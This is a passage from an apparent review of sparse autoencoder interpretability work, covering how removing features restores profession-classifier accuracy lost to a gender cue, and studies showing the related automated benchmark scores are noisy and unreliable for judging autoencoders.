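A score of 0 means removal recovers none of the accuracy lost to the unwanted cue, and 1 means full recovery. Applying the formula to the results of Marks and colleagues gives 0.86 for Pythia-70M and 0.30 for Gemma-2-2B without retraining, and about 1 for both with retraining.

Retraining can therefore change the score a great deal, and studies differ in whether they do it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training a modified classifier after the removal, so a high score shows that the classifier can learn to do without the cue. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) leaves the biased probe unchanged and adds the reconstruction error back, so a high score shows that the existing probe had been relying on the removed features.

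Later work repeated the basic result. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) proposes CircuitLasso, another way of finding the features that matter to an output, and uses the biographies to compare it with SHIFT in three language models. With CircuitLasso, the classifier's accuracy on profession was similar to that with SHIFT or slightly better, and its predictions matched gender close to 50% of the time.

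However, the automated test is a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it on an autoencoder with about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. Removing 10 features gave an average score of 0.17, and removing 500 gave 0.35. Changing the random seed shifted the 500-feature score so much that a single comparison between two autoencoders would be meaningful only if their scores differed by at least about 0.09.

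Chanin also tracked four autoencoders during training. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With 10 features, the score still fell for two of the four. On artificial data with known concepts, autoencoders that had recovered the concepts better tended to get lower scores when the test removed many features. Scores on a related test, which removes the features for one class and checks that probes for other classes still work, also got worse with training. Chanin concludes that neither test should be used to evaluate autoencoders.

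This may be because the score doesn't require any feature to match a concept. Several hundred poorly trained features may together cover most of the gender direction, so removing them weakens a biased probe just as well. Successfully removing a cue with a large group of features is therefore poor evidence that the individual features represent that cue. This doesn't undermine the results for the two profession classifiers, where balanced data showed directly what the removal changed.
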